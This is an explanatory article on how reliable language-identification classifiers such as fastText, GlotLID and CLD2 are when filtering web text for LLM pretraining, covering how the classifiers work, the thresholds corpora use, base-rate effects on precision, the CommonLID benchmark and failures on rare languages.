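# How reliable are language-identification filters in large pretraining pipelines?

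## What a language filter does and how its errors are counted

Language identification (LID) means automatically labeling text by language. Developers of large language models need it because most of their training text comes from the open web, where pages in hundreds of languages are mixed together and most carry no language label. Before training, developers run the text through a pipeline, a series of programs that clean it and discard most of it. In the language filtering step, a small classifier gives each page a language label and a confidence score, which the pipeline uses to keep or drop the page. The filter determines which pages count as English for an English-only model, and which language each page belongs to, and therefore how much text each language ends up with, for a multilingual one.

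Even a small error rate in these classifiers adds up to a lot of mislabeled text over billions of pages. The amount depends on the classifier's design, the text it receives and how common the wanted language is.

### From crawl to corpus

Most open corpora start from Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages that a nonprofit releases in monthly snapshots. Wenzek, Lachaux and colleagues (2020) report in *CCNet* that the February 2019 snapshot contained 24 terabytes of plain text from roughly 3 billion pages. They built the CCNet pipeline at Facebook to turn such snapshots into one clean corpus per language, and several later corpora reuse it.

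The pipeline first extracts the text from each page's HTML. Common Crawl supplies extracted text, but some developers prefer to run their own extractor on the raw pages, as in *WanJuan-CC* (2024), an English corpus. The pipeline then gives each page a language label with a score, and drops pages that are in unwanted languages or score below a threshold. Deduplication then removes repeated text, and quality filters remove menus, error messages, keyword lists and similar text, mostly using rules of thumb.

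*Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) describes an English corpus of three trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The language filter kept only web pages with an English score of at least 0.5, and this step alone removed 61.7% of the web data by bytes.

Not every pipeline follows this order, and the order affects which mistakes the classifier makes. Wenzek and colleagues deduplicate first, because pages in other languages contain a lot of English boilerplate, such as cookie warnings, which misleads the classifier. They tried both orders on 1% of a snapshot. When classification came first, the pipeline labeled many pages in low-resource languages (languages with little digital text available) as English, or discarded them because no language scored high enough.

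Developers use such small classifiers because they are fast. Wenzek and colleagues measured theirs at 1,000 documents per second on one processor core. At that rate, one core would need about 35 days to process 3 billion pages, and the 5,000 cores they had available would need ten minutes. More accurate identifiers exist, according to *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024), but they take more computation, and this step often has to process all the raw text.

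### How fastText labels a text

CCNet and many later pipelines use fastText, an open-source classifier from Facebook's AI researchers. Joulin, Grave and colleagues (2016), in *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification*, presented it as a general text classifier that was nearly as accurate as neural networks and took a tiny fraction of the time to train. The name fastText refers to both the method and several LID models built with it. The best known is lid.176. Its settings, given below, come from TigreGotico's *fastText lid.176*, the documentation for a conversion of the model to another file format.

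The software splits the text into words at the spaces, then breaks each word into character n-grams, which are runs of *n* neighbouring characters. lid.176 uses runs of two, three and four. A mark at each end of the word distinguishes n-grams at its beginning or end from those in the middle (Bojanowski, Grave and colleagues, 2016, *Enriching Word Vectors with Subword Information*). With an underscore as the mark, the word *the* becomes `_the_` and yields nine n-grams: `_t`, `th`, `he`, `e_`, `_th`, `the`, `he_`, `_the` and `the_`. In fastText's *Language identification* (2017), a walkthrough for training a small identifier, accuracy rises from about 96.5% with whole words to above 98.5% with n-grams of two to four characters. The n-grams also let the classifier handle misspelled words and words that never occurred in training.

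Each feature then gets a vector, a short list of numbers learned in training. In lid.176 the list has 16 numbers. Each of 40,010 common words has its own vector. There are too many possible n-grams to store a vector for each, so a hash function, a fixed rule that turns any string of characters into a whole number, assigns each n-gram to one of 2 million buckets, and the n-gram uses that bucket's vector.

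The next step averages all the vectors. If the text has $N$ features with vectors $z_1, \dots, z_N$, the text as a whole becomes

$$h = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} z_i .$$

Word order disappears here, apart from what the n-grams preserve. A whole web page is now 16 numbers.

Last, a linear layer multiplies $h$ by a vector $b_k$ for each language $k$, and a softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

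$$p_k = \frac{e^{\,b_k \cdot h}}{\sum_j e^{\,b_j \cdot h}} .$$

The language with the highest probability is the label, and that probability is the confidence score. lid.176 uses a hierarchical softmax, which arranges the languages as the leaves of a binary tree and multiplies the probabilities of the branches leading to each leaf. Finding the most likely label this way takes far fewer calculations but, according to fastText's *FAQ*, often lowers accuracy by a few percent.

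### What lid.176 covers, and its rivals

fastText's *Language identification* page lists 176 languages and three sources of training text: Wikipedia, Tatoeba (a website where volunteers post and translate example sentences) and SETimes (a collection of news from the Balkans). The model comes as a 126-megabyte file or a compressed, slightly less accurate 917-kilobyte one. Grave, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) used 400 million tokens of Wikipedia to build the original detector, which they describe in *Learning Word Vectors for 157 Languages*. All three sources consist mostly of edited prose or tidy sentences and lack forum posts, shop listings and malformed HTML.

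The list of languages reflects where the training text came from. It includes Volapük and Lojban, two constructed languages with very few speakers, but leaves out Hausa, Igbo and Zulu, which each have tens of millions.

Other identifiers turn up throughout the literature:

- CLD2 is an older Google tool that scores short character sequences with a naive Bayes classifier, a simple statistical method that treats each piece of evidence as independent.
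- CLD3 is Google's successor to it, a neural network with a single hidden layer that also works from character n-grams.
- langdetect is a software package that applies naive Bayes to character n-grams.
- OpenLID is a fastText model whose developers published the training data along with it.
- GlotLID is a fastText model with more than 2,000 labels.

Meta (formerly Facebook) has also released a later fastText model, *fastText lid218e*, which covers 218 languages. The name "fastText" alone therefore doesn't identify which model a paper used for language identification.

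### Where the errors come from

fastText's two million buckets are too few for every n-gram to have its own. Chinese alone has well over 20,000 characters, which makes 400 million possible pairs, or 200 per bucket, though most of those pairs never occur. In *GlotCC*, the paper for a corpus covering more than 1,000 languages, Kargaran, Yvon and Schütze (2024) trace a class of errors to these collisions. fastText does not distinguish n-grams that appeared in training from those that didn't, so even a string in a script wholly absent from the training data is assigned vectors learned from other languages. The filter can then confidently label the text as a language it has no connection to. They add that collisions inflate the probability of languages with a lot of training data or a large character set. To address these errors, they train GlotLID with extra labels for undetermined text and for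 noise.

Short text is hard for a simpler reason, as it has few features to average. A long page has thousands, and most pull in roughly the right direction, so the occasional misleading one has little effect. The text "OK" yields only six n-grams, so a single misleading bucket makes up a sixth of the evidence. "OK" is also valid text in dozens of languages. With lid.176, the software appends an end-of-line marker to every text. The marker has its own learned vector, which TigreGotico describes as a strong prior, meaning that it pulls towards certain languages whatever the text is. Its weight is negligible on a page but can matter on a two-word line. Grave and colleagues seem to have had little faith in short text too, since they kept only web lines longer than 100 characters.

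Long text can fail in a similar way if it consists of repeated characters or of words typed with a space between every letter, as Caswell, Breiner and colleagues (2020) report in *Language ID in the Wild*, a Google study of a very large web crawl. Repetition fills the average with copies of one n-gram, and spacing turns every letter into a separate word, which removes the sequences that distinguish one language from another. Web addresses are a milder case. CLD3 tends to label them English, according to *Multilingual Open Text Release 1* (2022), the paper describing a news corpus in 44 languages.

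A filter can also mislabel text in languages missing from its list. A softmax divides a total probability of 1 among the listed languages, with nothing set aside for "none of these", so lid.176 has to label a page in Hausa, which is not on its list, as some other language. Sometimes the probability spreads thinly over several languages, no score reaches the threshold, and the pipeline drops the page. But this works only if the scores are well calibrated, meaning that about nine in ten of all texts that score 0.9 have the right label, and nothing in fastText guarantees that for text unlike its training data. A language with a close relative on the list is at particular risk, since most of its n-grams will point to the relative.

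A page in two languages also gets one average and one label. Grave and colleagues avoided this by labelling every line separately. Most later pipelines label whole pages because models learn from connected text, even though some pages don't fit any single label.

### The thresholds that corpora use

The threshold is the one setting that developers can easily change. The table lists the threshold and scoring tool for some widely used corpora.

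| Corpus | Identifier | Unit that gets a label | Lowest score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text for fastText's word vectors (2018) | fastText | line | 0.8 |
| C4 (2019), English | langdetect | page | 0.99 |
| CC-100 (2019), 100 languages | fastText and an internal Facebook model | page | not stated; CCNet uses 0.5 |
| mC4 (2020), 101 languages | CLD3 | page | 0.7 |
| RefinedWeb (2023), English | fastText | page | 0.65 |
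| Dolma (2024), English | fastText | page | 0.5 |

C4 comes from *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), the Google paper that introduced the T5 model. Its developers could set a strict confidence threshold because a single month of Common Crawl still left them 750 gigabytes of English. In *mT5*, Xue, Constant and colleagues (2020) extended the recipe to 101 languages. To get enough text, they used all 71 monthly scrapes then available and lowered the threshold to 0.7.

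CC-100 is the least clearly documented entry. In *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) state that they followed CCNet and combined fastText's identifier with an internal one. They don't give a threshold or describe the internal model, so the 0.5 threshold is inferred from CCNet, and nobody outside Facebook can rerun the filter exactly. The filter for ROOTS, another multilingual corpus, is also incompletely documented. According to the *Survey on Data Selection for Language Models*, native speakers chose a threshold for each language, but the paper doesn't disclose the values.

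The scores in the last column come from different tools and aren't on a common scale, so they don't rank the filters from strict to loose. A naive Bayes classifier multiplies the evidence from every n-gram as if each were independent, which tends to push the winning probability very close to 1 on a page-length text. So C4's 0.99 threshold is probably easier to pass than it looks. RefinedWeb and Dolma use the same fastText model, so their scores can be compared, and RefinedWeb is stricter.

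Raising a classifier's threshold lets in less foreign text but discards more text in the wanted language. The *Survey* warns that strict English filters can disproportionately remove text in the dialects of minority groups, which differs more from the classifier's training data. It attributes the looser settings of recent English corpora partly to larger models' need for more text.

### Counting the errors

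A filter can keep text it should drop or drop text it should keep, and no single number captures both kinds of error. In a hypothetical crawl of 1,000 pages, 400 are in English and 600 are not. An English filter keeps 392 of the English pages and drops 8. It also keeps 3 of the other pages by mistake.

Recall is the share of text in a language that receives the right label, here 392 of 400, or 98%. The false positive rate is the share of text not in the language that wrongly receives its label, here 3 of 600, or 0.5%. Precision is the share of text with a given label that is in that language. The filter kept 395 pages and 392 of them are English, so precision is 99.24% and the remaining 0.76% is contamination.

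Papers often merge precision $P$ and recall $R$ into one figure, F1, which is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

In the example it comes to 0.986. For an identifier with many languages, researchers usually report macro-averaged F1, the plain average of each language's F1, so Lojban counts for as much as English. That is a sensible way to judge coverage, but it gives little idea of how clean an English corpus will be, because English is only one of the 176 languages in the average.

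What developers of a corpus need is the precision on their own crawl, and this depends on something outside the classifier, namely how common the language is in the text to begin with. That share is the base rate. Caswell and colleagues give the relation. If the language makes up a share $x$ of the crawl, and the classifier has recall $r$ and false positive rate $f$, then

$$\text{precision in the crawl} = \frac{xr}{xr + (1-x)f}.$$

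The numerator is the text the filter correctly keeps, and the denominator adds the text it wrongly keeps. With the invented figures $x = 0.4$, $r = 0.98$ and $f = 0.005$, the result is 0.392 / 0.395, or 99.24% again.

That is excellent as a percentage, but the absolute amounts are large. If the finished corpus has 15 trillion tokens, and English and foreign pages are equally long on average, it contains about 114 billion foreign tokens. That is roughly two thirds the size of the whole of C4, which Soldaini and colleagues put at 175 billion. A developer could fairly call this corpus English, yet a model trained on it would have seen more foreign text than some earlier models saw text of any kind. The filter would also have removed about 300 billion tokens of good English.

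A filter's precision falls as the target language becomes rarer in the crawl. With the same 98% recall and 0.5% false positive rate, a filter for a language that makes up 1% of the crawl correctly keeps 0.98% of all pages and wrongly keeps 0.495%, so its precision is 66%. The same classifier would reach 99.5% precision on a test set with equal amounts of text inside and outside the language. For languages far rarer than 1%, the wrongly kept pages far outnumber the correct ones. Because precision on a balanced test set is a poor guide to precision on a crawl, Caswell and colleagues want every evaluation to include the false positive rate.

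The formula is hard to apply to a real corpus because all three inputs are uncertain. The share $x$ usually comes from running a language identifier over the web, so it includes that identifier's errors. Caswell and colleagues advise scepticism towards published figures on the web's languages for this reason. The false positive rate $f$ depends on which other languages the crawl contains and in what proportions, since a classifier may almost never mistake Japanese for English but quite often mistake Nigerian Pidgin for it.

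Recall and false positive rate are normally measured on test sets, which tend to be easier than web text. The same version of GlotLID reaches a macro-averaged F1 of 0.991 on held-out text from its own training sources and 0.882 on translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Kargaran and colleagues think the most likely cause of the lower score is that religious texts dominate the training data for some of those languages. Their tests also follow a common practice of letting the classifier choose only among languages in the benchmark. The choice can't be narrowed this way on a crawl, which also contains pages in languages the classifier has no label for. Measuring a filter's performance on web text requires collecting real web pages and having people who read the languages label them by hand.

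## CommonLID: eight identifiers tested on human-labelled web text

In January 2026 a group led by the Common Crawl Foundation, the nonprofit behind the web archive, released *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026), a test set of web text that more than eighty volunteers labelled by language. The group ran eight identifiers on it, and all eight scored lower than on FLORES+, a standard test set of 997 sentences that professional translators have put into 222 language varieties. For the fastText models the gap is 20 points or more. Part of the gap comes from how messy web text is, and part from how the group built the test.

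### How the volunteers labeled the text

The pages came from two Common Crawl snapshots, one from 2024 and one from 2025. A random sample would have contained too few pages in most languages to be useful, so the group used fastText, OpenLID and GlotLID to pick candidates. Each identifier selected up to 1,000 pages per language from each snapshot, for a maximum of 6,000 per language. Up to 4,000 more per language came from MADLAD-400, a multilingual web corpus that Google had filtered with a different type of identifier. Simple rules then removed short and noisy pages.

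Most of the volunteers were language-technology researchers, and anyone who labeled 100 pages could become a co-author. A volunteer chose a language, received a page that might contain it, and highlighted the parts in that language. They also marked any other languages they recognized.

The group split the pages at line breaks and dropped lines that were shorter than 10 characters or contained only numbers, web addresses or emoji. Some volunteers had pressed "select all" on pages that were partly in English, which left English lines filed under other languages. To remove these, the group ran langid.py, an older naive Bayes identifier, and deleted short lines that it labeled English and longer lines that it labeled English with a probability above 0.7. They exempted five languages, including Scottish Gaelic, Nigerian Pidgin and Shona, because langid.py mistook too much of them for English.

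The finished benchmark has 373,230 lines in 109 language varieties, with a mean length of about 215 characters.

Only 12.9% of lines had labels from two or more volunteers (67,625 of the 523,154 lines collected before the last rounds of cleaning). The volunteers disagreed on 2,137 of these, or 3.2%. More than half of the disagreements were between two kinds of Arabic, such as "Arabic" and "Modern Standard Arabic", where both labels can be right. Others involved boilerplate such as "Post a Comment", which volunteers had filed under Indonesian, Malayalam, Vietnamese, Swahili and English. Without the mislabeled English boilerplate, disagreement falls to 2.3%. That rate is low, but many languages had only one volunteer, so no second reader checked their labels.

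### Scores on clean text and on web text

The table shows macro-averaged F1 on a scale of 0 to 100. Each score is averaged over only the languages that the identifier covers, and the number of those languages is in parentheses.

| Identifier | Type | FLORES+ | CommonLID |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlotLID | fastText | 96.5 (204) | 68.6 (96) |
| fastText, NLLB model | fastText | 92.2 (182) | 72.6 (74) |
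| OpenLID-v2 | fastText | 90.4 (193) | 68.0 (76) |
| CLD2 | naive Bayes | 87.8 (105) | 79.3 (68) |
| FUN-LangID | shared character strings | 86.2 (165) | 57.8 (86) |
| pyFranc | three-letter sequences | 80.4 (160) | 61.3 (70) |
| CLD3 | small neural network | 71.5 (78) | 66.2 (55) |
| AfroLID | transformer for African languages | 67.9 (49) | 43.5 (23) |

The fastText model in the second row is the 218-language model that Meta built for its translation project, No Language Left Behind (NLLB). Many English corpora rely on an older fastText model, lid.176. These scores don't directly measure how well lid.176 performs.

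GlotLID loses 28 points between the two tests, while CLD2 loses fewer than 9. Training data is a plausible reason. Google trained CLD2 on web pages, whereas the developers of GlotLID and OpenLID used curated sources and left out web text because it is noisy. *OpenLID-v3* (2026) reports that builders of large corpora such as FineWeb and HPLT use GlotLID and OpenLID.

*FastSpell* (Bañón, Zaragoza-Bernabeu and colleagues, 2024) did test the compressed version of lid.176. It used single sentences, many of them web text that people had checked, to test how well each language was told apart from its close relatives. The F1 scores for lid.176, with CLD2's in parentheses, were 0.93 (0.89) on Spanish, 0.92 (0.97) on Czech, 0.81 (0.87) on Galician and 0.43 (0.78) on Nynorsk, the less common of the two written forms of Norwegian. lid.176 also scored about 0.99 on Macedonian, Albanian and Turkish, but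 those test sentences came from SETimes, which is one of its training sources. English wasn't tested.

### How much of the drop to believe

CommonLID tests identifiers on single lines, while most pipelines label whole pages, which give the classifier much more text. A score of 69 therefore doesn't mean that a pipeline mislabels 31% of web pages.

The languages in this benchmark are very unequal in size, which also affects the macro-averaged scores. Uzbek has 43,189 lines and English 27,461, but Ukrainian has two and Polish one. Thirteen of the 109 varieties have fewer than ten lines. Suppose an identifier gets the one Polish line right and also labels nine of the other 373,229 lines Polish. Its false positive rate for Polish is very low, at 0.0024%, but its precision is 10% and its F1 is 0.18. The same nine mistakes on FLORES+, where Polish has 997 sentences, would barely lower the F1. Some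 of the gap between the two columns must therefore come from class sizes and would appear even if the web lines were as clean as the translated ones.

English has little effect on such an average. If the NLLB model's F1 on English fell from 99 to 90, its average over 74 languages would drop by about 0.12 points.

The way the group picked its sample cuts in two directions. Pages in a language that none of the identifiers recognized never reached a volunteer, so the test misses some of the worst failures of recall. But the sample probably also has too many false positives from the three identifiers that did the picking. For a rare language, a large part of the 1,000 pages that GlotLID labels with it can be something else, as the base-rate formula implies, and the volunteers then labeled some of that material correctly. CLD2 chose no pages, so its particular mistakes got in only by chance. This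 could account for some of its lead. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues acknowledge that using the same models for selection and testing may have skewed the results. (For fastText the two may not be the same model, as they cite the original fastText papers for the selection step and NLLB for the test.)

The cleaning made the test easier in the ways that matter most for an English corpus. It removed the shortest lines, and short lines are the hardest to identify. It also removed lines labelled as other languages that langid.py, a statistical classifier, classified as English. Most of these were presumably English, but any that were in another language were the kind of text that an English filter would wrongly let through.

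The identifiers' averages also cover different languages. CLD2's 79.3 covers 68 languages and GlotLID's 68.6 covers 96, and the extra languages are probably harder. If languages an identifier doesn't cover count as zero, GlotLID leads CLD2 by 60.4 to 49.5. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues also pooled CommonLID with five other test sets and compared seven of the identifiers on 76 languages that all seven cover. GlotLID came first with 91.6, followed by CLD2 with 84.7, OpenLID with 78.5 and the NLLB model with 77.7. Average false positive rates were 0.1% for GlotLID, 0.2% for CLD2 and 0.5% for the other two. However, the pool includes a lot of clean text and Bible translations, and GlotLID's training data for many of its rarer languages came mostly from the Bible, so it remains unclear which identifier is best on web text.

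Two smaller factors affect the scores in opposite directions. When volunteers disagreed for good reason, the benchmark keeps one copy of the line for each label, so every identifier gets at least one copy wrong, which lowers its score. The group also lowercased all text and removed digits and symbols before testing, which they found made the identifiers more robust, so a pipeline that passes raw text to its classifier would probably do worse.

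I think the safest reading is that the drop is real but that its size is uncertain.

 Other tests on informal text point the same way.

### Language models as identifiers

Ortiz Suarez and colleagues also tested four OpenAI chat models on 15,000 lines from the pooled test sets, giving them a plain instruction and no examples. GPT-5, the best of the four, had an F1 of 91.8 on the 76 shared languages, close to GlotLID's 93.5. It scored 66.6 on African languages, against 90.6 for GlotLID, and 70.3 on the 1,351 languages that GlotLID shares with FUN-LangID, against 90.0. The last comparison favours GlotLID, because for many of those languages the test text and most of GlotLID's training data are both Bible text. *What Language is This?* (Meister, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier test by Chen and colleagues (2024), in which ChatGPT scored close to zero on more than half of 670 languages.

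GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models may well have closed some of the gap. The computation they need is a harder problem. On a laptop chip, the NLLB fastText model labeled 10,867 sentences per second, while AfroLID, a transformer far smaller than GPT-5, labeled 66. At those speeds, 3 billion sentences would take fastText about three days and AfroLID nearly a year and a half. A graphics processor would speed up AfroLID considerably, but a chat model needs vastly more computation than either, so it is better suited to checking a sample of what a fast filter has kept.

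### Accuracy by length

Text length matters a lot up to about a sentence and only a little after that. In *Identifying Open Challenges in Language Identification*, van der Goot (2025) retrained five kinds of classifier from scratch, including fastText, using training and test texts of at most 10, 100 or 1,000 characters in 10, 100 or 1,000 languages. In most combinations, the classifiers did about as well with 100 characters as with 1,000, although some of the sources consist of single sentences not much longer than 100 characters. At 10 characters, even the strongest of the five, the pretrained multilingual language model Glot500, performed poorly. The classifiers did worst on text from a domain missing from the training data.

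Meister and colleagues report accuracy at finer length intervals for fastText, which they trained and tested on Wikipedia paragraphs in 235 languages. It labeled 90.7% of paragraphs correctly at 101 to 150 characters, 94.6% at 201 to 300, and about 96.3% beyond 500, so its error rate on the shortest paragraphs was about two and a half times that on the longest. CLD2, an older tool, shows the same pattern. Kocmi and Bojar (2017), in *LanideNN*, measured its accuracy at 97.9% on government documents averaging 17,000 characters and 89.1% on lines averaging 142, though the two sets cover different languages.

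The best evidence on text under 100 characters concerns GlotLID. Radoła, Crego and Yvon (2026), in *Improving Language Identification for Code-Switched Utterances with Integer Linear Programming*, tested it on sentences from FLORES and then on the single words of those sentences. GlotLID gave the correct language a mean probability of 0.98 for sentences and 0.31 for words. For most single words that probability was near zero, so a confidence threshold would discard them or, worse, pass them under a wrong label. GlotLID labelled the line "i the same lady how u doing" Norwegian. Wolof, Swahili and Filipino often appeared among its ten most likely languages for English words.

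Radoła and colleagues suspect hash collisions, since GlotLID hashes the n-grams of more than 2,000 labels into one million buckets. But the same design retrained on only 125 labels performed almost the same, so the number of labels can't be the main problem. Adding up to a million single words per language to the training data and doubling the number of buckets raised F1 by 0.14 on texts of 6 to 10 characters but didn't change it on longer ones. The mean probability for a single word rose only to 0.50, so even the improved model is often unsure.

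Burchell, a lead author of CommonLID, advises distrusting any text shorter than about five to seven tokens. The benchmark's own cutoff of 10 characters, about two words, is lenient by that standard, and some of its lines may be too short for anyone to label.

Some short sentences have no single correct language label. *CHALIS* (Tichý and Libovický, 2026) collects sentences that native speakers or advanced students accepted as correct in two related languages, such as the Czech and Slovak *Je to obrovský problém* ("It is a huge problem"). OpenLID labeled 91% of the Czech–Slovak sentences Czech, while fastText labeled 62% of them Slovak, so the label such text receives depends on the identifier's built-in bias.

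### Tweets, odd spelling and boilerplate

The fastText models lose about as much on tweets as on CommonLID. *DIVERS-Bench* (Ojo, Kamel and Adelani, 2025) reports that, counting supported languages only, GlotLID's F1 fell from 95.7 on FLORES to 71.8 on tweets, and fastText's from 93.3 to 71.1. The older langid.py did better than both on tweets, at 77.4. The tweet averages cover only six languages, so a low score on one language moves them a lot. It's also unclear which fastText model was tested. The paper lists the 176-language model and counts 99 of the 201 FLORES languages as covered. Such a model couldn't average above 50 over all 201, but the paper reports 85.6.

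Ortiz Suarez and colleagues got milder results on their own social media set, which has 300 lines per language. GlotLID scored 85.8 and the NLLB fastText model 84.9, each on more than 60 languages. They removed symbols and digits, which may have helped because social media posts contain many of both.

Tichý and Libovický isolated particular kinds of noise by altering clean text with a program. Before the changes all the identifiers were nearly perfect. The effects were very uneven:

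- Russian, Ukrainian, Bulgarian, Serbian and Macedonian in Latin letters: fastText, OpenLID and GlotLID all scored zero.
- English with a space between every letter: fastText scored 0.12 and the others zero.
- Czech, Slovak and Vietnamese without accents: most scores stayed above 0.80.
- Latin letters swapped for identical-looking Greek or Cyrillic ones: most scores for Czech and Slovak stayed above 0.90, but OpenLID fell to 0.54 on English.

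Because a program generated these texts, the scores don't measure how often such text appears in a crawl. Romanized Russian is common in some parts of the web, while spaced-out English is presumably rare.

Identifiers tend to mislabel names, citations and page elements such as tags, all of which are common in web text. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues list several examples. GlotLID labeled a row of tags naming the Champions League, Liverpool and Real Madrid as Banjar, a language of Indonesia. It also labeled the title of a piano quartet by Gabriel Fauré as Afrikaans, a boxing reference with a web address as Scots, and a citation of the blog Language Log as Manx. Common Crawl's dataset announcement, *CommonLID* (2026), adds a citation about Nigerian states that an identifier labeled as Dagbani, a language of Ghana, and a French list of rating categories labeled as Maltese.

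Proper names carry little information about the language around them, and a citation may contain hardly anything else. GlotLID has some 1,900 labels, many of them obscure, to which it can wrongly assign such a line. An English corpus loses only a few lines this way, but Manx is so rare on the web that the same errors can ruin a Manx corpus. These are hand-picked examples, however, and neither source gives the share of errors that names and boilerplate cause.

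### UniLID, a rival built from a tokenizer

Meister and colleagues propose a replacement for fastText called UniLID. It borrows from tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens for a language model. UniLID has one vocabulary of 100,000 tokens for all languages, and for each language it learns how probable each token is. To label a text $s$, it finds the likeliest way of cutting $s$ into tokens under each language $\ell$ and multiplies the probabilities of those tokens:

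$$\text{score}_\ell(s) = \max_{v \in T(s)} \prod_{m} \phi_\ell[v_m].$$

Here $T(s)$ is the set of all ways to split $s$ into tokens, $v_m$ is the $m$-th token of a given split, and $\phi_\ell[v_m]$ is that token's probability in language $\ell$. UniLID picks the language with the highest score. Suppose English gives the token *the* a probability of 0.03, while the most probable split in Finnish, which hardly uses that token, is three single letters at 0.01 each. English then scores 0.03 and Finnish 0.000001. UniLID ignores word order, as fastText does, but it learns each language separately, so developers can add a language without retraining the rest.

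With the same training data, fastText and UniLID do about equally well on clean text. On FLORES-200, fastText has an F1 of 0.938 and UniLID 0.931. On a held-out test with 1,940 labels, fastText scores 0.933 and UniLID 0.916, but two corrections for languages with little or unusual training data raise UniLID to 0.949. The differences are larger when text or training data is scarce, or when the text is damaged. All figures below are accuracy on the Wikipedia paragraphs in 235 languages.

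| Condition | fastText | UniLID |
|---|---|---|
| 5 training paragraphs per language | 10.5% | 69.5% |
| 500 training paragraphs per language | 94.6% | 95.6% |
| Test paragraphs of 101–150 characters | 90.7% | 93.0% |
| Test paragraphs over 1,000 characters | 96.3% | 96.6% |
| 10% of characters replaced at random | 94.0% | 94.4% |
| 25% replaced | 89.3% | 85.6% |
| 50% replaced | 62.6% | 47.5% |

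Heavy corruption hurts UniLID more than fastText because one wrong letter can break a long, probable token into several improbable pieces, while fastText can still use the n-grams on either side. UniLID's advantage on short text also has limits. In a separate test with 1,940 labels, its accuracy was 79.5% on texts under 30 characters and 97.7% on texts of 75 to 150 characters.

Meister and colleagues also tested both classifiers, trained only on the Wikipedia paragraphs, on short sentences from Tatoeba. UniLID's F1 was 0.42 and fastText's was 0.16. These very poor scores show the combined effect of short text and an unfamiliar domain. But the training set was tiny by fastText's standards, so the result doesn't predict how a full-size model such as lid.176 would do.

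UniLID has a lower F1 than fastText in every non-Latin script that Meister and colleagues report separately, with a gap of 0.25 for Greek, because the data used to build its vocabulary was mostly in Latin script. With 1,940 labels, it also takes nearly twice as long per text.

On CommonLID, UniLID labels 84.8% of the lines correctly if an answer such as "Modern Standard Arabic" counts as right for a line marked "Arabic". Its macro-averaged F1 on the same lines is only 72.2, as would be expected if the benchmark's tiny classes pull such averages down. Meister and colleagues give no fastText score under these rules, so the two can't be compared on web text. UniLID also assigns 32,525 of the lines, nearly 9%, to languages that aren't in the benchmark.

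## Rare languages: Google's 2020 crawl and the audit of public corpora

A classifier that is almost perfect on test data can still collect a nearly worthless corpus for a language that is rare on the web. Researchers at Google found this in 2020, when they tried to gather web text in a thousand languages for translation and speech recognition. For many of the rarer languages, human reviewers judged only about 5% of the sentences to be in the right language.

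### High test scores and unusable corpora

Caswell and colleagues started from CLD3, Google's small neural network over character n-grams, and trained versions of it on up to 1,629 language varieties, with an average of 800,000 tokens each. The text came from Wikipedia, from websites known to publish in a particular language, and from native speakers who wrote sentences on request. Every language got the same amount of training text. If the amounts had matched each language's share of the web, there would have been so little Quechua that the model would hardly ever have predicted it. Balanced training avoids this, but the model then doesn't account for how rare Quechua is, so it predicts it too often.

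On held-out text from the same sources, the version with 212 languages had a median F1 of 98.2% and an average of 96.1%. With all 1,629 languages, the median was 97.9% and the average 90.4%, so F1 was very high for most languages, and a minority with lower scores lowered the average.

The group never ran the 1,629-language version on the web. A first, limited crawl used a model with 648 languages, and its output was so noisy that the group switched to a 224-language model to study the errors. That model had a median F1 of 96.8%, and they ran it on about 100 billion documents. As a precaution, they had the model label every sentence on a page, assigned the page the most common label, and discarded any sentence with a different label. Most of the resulting corpora were still too noisy to use.

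For each of seventeen languages, the group sampled 100 to 1,000 crawled sentences labeled as that language. Raters who spoke the language fluently, or spoke a close relative, judged that 1% of the sentences labeled Zhuang were Zhuang. The figure was 2.1% for Aymara, 5% for Oromo and 49% for Twi. Divehi, the language of the Maldives, reached 98.8%. Seventeen languages are a small sample out of hundreds, but none of the other sixteen reached 50%.

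### Ten thousand pages among a hundred billion

Caswell and colleagues use a worked example to explain how this can happen. Suppose the web has 100 billion pages and 10,000 of them are in the wanted language. The classifier has a recall of 99% and a false positive rate of 0.01%. It then keeps

$$0.99 \times 10{,}000 = 9{,}900$$

pages that are in the language, and

$$0.0001 \times 100{,}000{,}000{,}000 = 10{,}000{,}000$$

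pages that aren't. (The other pages number slightly under 100 billion, which makes no difference.) The share of the corpus in the right language is 9,900 out of 10,009,900, or just under 0.1%.

The classifier in the example has 99% precision on a balanced test set, but on the web, text in other languages outnumbers text in the target language ten million to one.

A false positive rate of 0.01% is realistic, since the group's own n-gram model averaged 0.0108% over 212 languages. For half of the example corpus to be correct, the rate would have to be roughly a thousand times lower, at about one page in ten million. Ordinary test sets are too small to detect such a rate. The translated benchmark FLORES+ has 2,009 sentences per language variety when its two parts are combined, or roughly 450,000 in all. A classifier that wrongly gave a particular label to one sentence in a million, ten times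 the required rate, would more likely than not make no such mistake on FLORES+, and its measured false positive rate would be zero.

An average false positive rate can also hide the errors that matter most. Because English is so common online, how often a model mistakes it for Nigerian Pidgin largely determines what the Pidgin corpus contains. Caswell and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the rate against the web's major languages in particular.

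### What filled the corpora

The wrong text in each rare language's corpus tended to be of one particular kind, probably because pages with the same defect produce similar n-grams, so the model gives them all the same label. The table gives the worst cases of several kinds. The shares are approximate because Caswell and colleagues estimated them by searching the text for simple patterns.

| Kind of text | Label it received | Share of that corpus |
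|---|---|---|
| Broken HTML | Dimli (Turkey) | 93.1% |
| Misrendered PDFs | Varhadi (India) | 90.8% |
| Letters separated by spaces | Lambadi (India) | 72.1% |
| Strings of capitalized words | Nigerian Fulfulde | 64.5% |
| Sentences with the English word "essay" | Oromo (Ethiopia) | 64.4% |
| Repeated characters | Bodo (India), in Bengali script | 50.9% |
| Web addresses | Fula (West Africa) | 44.5% |

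An n-gram model can confuse two languages that look nothing alike, as happened with Oromo and English. The four-letter sequence "essa" is the fifth most common in real Oromo text. It also appears in the English word "essay", which some web pages repeat endlessly, apparently to attract students who want to buy one. Each repetition gives the model more evidence that the page is in Oromo. Half of the sentences in the "Oromo" corpus contained "essay" at least three times. Of the ten most common four-letter sequences in that corpus, only "essa" was among the thousand most common in real Oromo.

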